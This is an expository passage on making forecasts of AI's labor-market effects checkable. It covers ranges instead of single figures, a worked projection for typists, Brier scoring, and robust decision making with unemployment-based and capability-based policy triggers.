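Manski objects to exact ten-year figures, such as the $337 billion deficit estimate, because of what he calls the law of decreasing credibility. The stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. An analyst can always narrow a wide range to a single number by assuming more, but the added precision comes from the assumptions, not the data.

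One result is what Manski calls dueling certitudes, in which analysts with different strong assumptions publish exact numbers that contradict each other. For example, one study estimated that automation put 47 percent of American jobs at risk, and another estimated 9 percent. Each figure looks like a measurement, but a reader who sees both learns mainly that experts disagree. If the researchers had started from assumptions that both sides accepted, they would have had to publish a much wider range.

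A projection should give a range, even though people usually defend single numbers by saying that decision-makers insist on them. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly told an economist who offered him a range that ranges were for cattle, a story Manski has repeated. A decision-maker who needs one number can take the middle of a range, but cannot work out the range from the middle alone.

Manski's argument also justifies projecting a direction without a size when assumptions weak enough for most people to accept put the whole range on one side of zero. If the range falls on one side of zero only under a strong assumption, such as full employment in 2035, the direction is no more credible than an exact number would be.

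### When "directional" becomes an excuse

Calling a projection directional can keep it from being checked, as can leaving out dates and conditions, which Tetlock objects to. If someone acts on an exact figure in a consultant's report and loses money, the consultant can reply that the figure was "only directional". Publishers should therefore leave out exact figures that they don't want readers to rely on.

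A more serious problem is that a direction can hide the extreme outcomes that matter most. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that employment in some sector grows by 3 percent and a 15 percent chance that it falls by 20 percent. "Employment will probably rise" is true, but the average outcome is a fall of 0.45 percent (0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20), and the only reason to prepare is the 15 percent chance of a large fall. The economists the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed put the chance of rapid AI progress at about 15 percent.

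Careful wording can fix vagueness, but no statement about direction can show how extreme the outcomes could be. The projection also needs a range and, where a bad outcome would be very harmful, a description of that outcome with its own probability.

### A form of statement

A directional projection that people can check and use should name the quantity, the dates, what it is compared with, the probability of the direction, a rough range, the assumptions, what would reverse it, and when its author will review it. For example, TechInformed reports that the BLS projects employment of word processors and typists to fall 34 percent by 2035, which the bureau attributes both to other workers taking over the typing and to machine learning. The probabilities and range in the next table are illustrative, not the bureau's.

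| Part of the statement | Rewritten projection |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of word processors and typists employed in the United States, as counted by BLS |
| Dates | 2025 and 2035 |
| Comparison | The 2025 number, and the percentage change in all office and administrative support jobs |
| Probability of the direction | 95% that the number falls, and 90% that it falls by a larger percentage than office support as a whole (illustrative) |
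| Rough range | A fall of 10 to 50 percent, with an 80% chance of containing the outcome (illustrative) |
| Assumptions | Nearly full employment in 2035, no major war or pandemic, technology advancing at about its past pace |
| What would reverse it | Employers hire many typists to check documents drafted by AI, or BLS widens the definition of the occupation |
| Review | Every year when BLS updates its projections, beginning in 2027, with a final score when it publishes the 2035 count |

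The probability and the range have to agree. Suppose the 80 percent range is a fall of 10 to 50 percent, which is −0.105 to −0.693 on a logarithmic scale. If outcomes on that scale follow a bell curve, its center is −0.399, a fall of about 33 percent. The ends of an 80 percent range are 1.28 standard deviations from the center, so the standard deviation is 0.294 / 1.28, or 0.23. No change is then 1.7 standard deviations from the center, which gives a 96 percent chance of a fall. A forecaster who stated the same range but only a 70 percent chance of a fall would be contradicting themselves.

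By the same calculation, the projected decline for typists is a safe bet, but the one for customer service representatives is not. BLS projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent. Even if the standard deviation for this much larger occupation were only half as big, the chance of a fall would be about 67 percent.

The 95 percent must apply whether or not the assumptions hold, since otherwise the forecaster could blame every miss on them. Stating the assumptions is still useful because it helps explain a miss afterward. Taylor describes how the Bank of England reran the models behind its August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices and other global developments. Those changes accounted for much of the forecast's largest error, in late 2022, when inflation was far higher than predicted. Someone reviewing the typist projection in 2036 could likewise check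 whether a recession or a wrong view of typing caused a miss.

For typists, the assumed pace of AI progress affects the size of the projected change in employment more than its direction. Faster progress would probably make the fall larger, but even if AI stopped improving, other workers would keep typing their own documents. For computer programmers, AI could remove tasks or increase demand for software, so a change in the pace of progress could reverse the direction.

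The full statement is too long for a headline, but a headline can use "BLS will probably count fewer typists in 2035 than in 2025 (95 percent)" as long as the rest is easy to find. When the forecast is reviewed each year, every version should stay on record with its own score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sensibly issues new projections every year because uncertainty about AI is so high, but a forecaster who keeps revising can end up being judged only on the last and easiest version.

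### Scoring the probability

Tetlock and colleagues graded their 25-year forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The 95 percent forecast that the number of typists will fall scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 if the number falls and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it rises.

Unlike a hit rate, the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating how sure they really are. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

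(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, and the second is unavoidable uncertainty. If the true chance of a fall is 80 percent, stating 80 percent gives an expected score of 0.16, and exaggerating to 95 percent raises it to 0.1825.

One outcome cannot show which forecaster was better, because even an overconfident forecaster will usually get a single claim right. Over 20 claims stated at 95 percent, a forecaster who gets 19 right has an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. One who gets 16 right has an average of 0.1825 and would have scored better by stating 80 percent throughout.

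The score also needs to be compared with that of a naive model. Always stating 50 percent scores 0.25, which is usually too easy to beat. For the 22 major occupational groups from 2014 to 2024, stating an 82 percent chance of growth for each would have scored 0.149. A forecaster would have needed a lower score to show any knowledge of particular groups.

A good Brier score is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates the chance of rare extremes well. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance and a forecaster states 1 percent, the stated probability is too low by a factor of five, but the expected penalty is only 0.04² = 0.0016. That is less than a tenth of the expected penalty for stating 95 percent when the true chance is 80 percent. Forecasters competing for the best score therefore have little incentive to get the probability of mass unemployment right. The range needs a separate check, because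 a Brier score for direction treats a fall of 1 percent and a fall of 60 percent as the same outcome. Over many projections, about 80 percent of outcomes should land inside the 80 percent ranges.

### Decisions that need only a direction

A projected direction is enough for a decision if the best choice would be the same at both ends of the range. A community college considering a new course for typists would make the same choice whether the occupation was going to shrink by 10 percent or by 50.

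Similarly, a college that can afford to expand only one program, for either medical assistants or office clerks, needs to know which occupation will do better, but not by how much. The record of past projections best supports this use when the projected difference is large. Employers still hire in shrinking occupations, so a projected decline is a stronger reason not to expand a course than to close it.

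The college does need to know the size of the change to decide how many places to add. It can partly avoid this need by adding places in steps, for example 30 a year for as long as graduates keep finding work. This replaces one decision based on a ten-year projection with several based on recent results. It works for courses because they are fairly cheap to start and stop, but it would not work for a hospital that takes six years to plan and build.

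### Decisions that need a size

A direction is nearly useless for planning a benefits budget. Suppose the government pays every unemployed person $10,000 a year, and the labor force in 2030 is 174 million. Unemployment that year is 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9 percent in the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, so the program would cost about $68 billion, $80 billion or $207 billion. A finance ministry told only that AI will raise unemployment would not know whether to plan for $80 billion or $207 billion.

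Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, developed robust decision making for problems like this, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts start with several possible plans and use a computer to test each one in many plausible futures, often thousands. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise it to handle those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

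The next table does this on a small scale for the benefits program. The third plan sets aside $80 billion and automatically releases more whenever unemployment has been above 6 percent for three months. We assume the delay leaves a quarter of the extra need unmet.

| Plan | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $70 billion | $2 billion unused | $10 billion short | $137 billion short |
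| Fixed $210 billion | $142 billion unused | $130 billion unused | $3 billion unused |
| $80 billion plus trigger | $12 billion unused | Exactly enough | $32 billion short |

The plan with a trigger avoids both very large errors, and nobody has to decide how likely the extreme scenario is. The choice still depends on values. Judged by their worst cases, the large fund is better than the trigger if leaving a dollar of need unmet is more than about four times as bad as leaving a dollar unused. The method also depends on which futures the analysts think of, so Goodhart's complaint about scenarios applies. Testing thousands of combinations reduces this problem, but the tests can only vary factors that someone has put into the model.

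A preset trigger lets planners act on a measurement instead of a forecast. The US Extended Benefits program, for example, lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment passes certain thresholds. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for AI policy more generally. In one of their examples, planners would have to revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. That trigger was already close by November 2026, when models were reportedly finishing tasks that take a person about a week.

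A capability trigger suits safety measures, because waiting for harm could mean acting too late. Sarma and colleagues think governments can base measures to help workers on observed effects, such as displacement. This makes sense because years can pass between a capability and its effect on jobs, and paying benefits early would help few people. But a trigger based only on the unemployment rate would miss the fall in labor force participation that the surveyed economists expect. A second trigger based on participation among people aged 25 to 54 would detect much of that fall without reacting to ordinary retirement.

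Triggers can also go off for the wrong reason. A recession would raise unemployment above 6 percent whether or not AI was involved. This hardly matters for benefits, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. It would matter for a program that retrained accountants as electricians, since many of the accountants might get their old jobs back when the economy recovered. Such a program needs a more specific trigger, such as a year-long fall in accounting jobs while total employment is growing.
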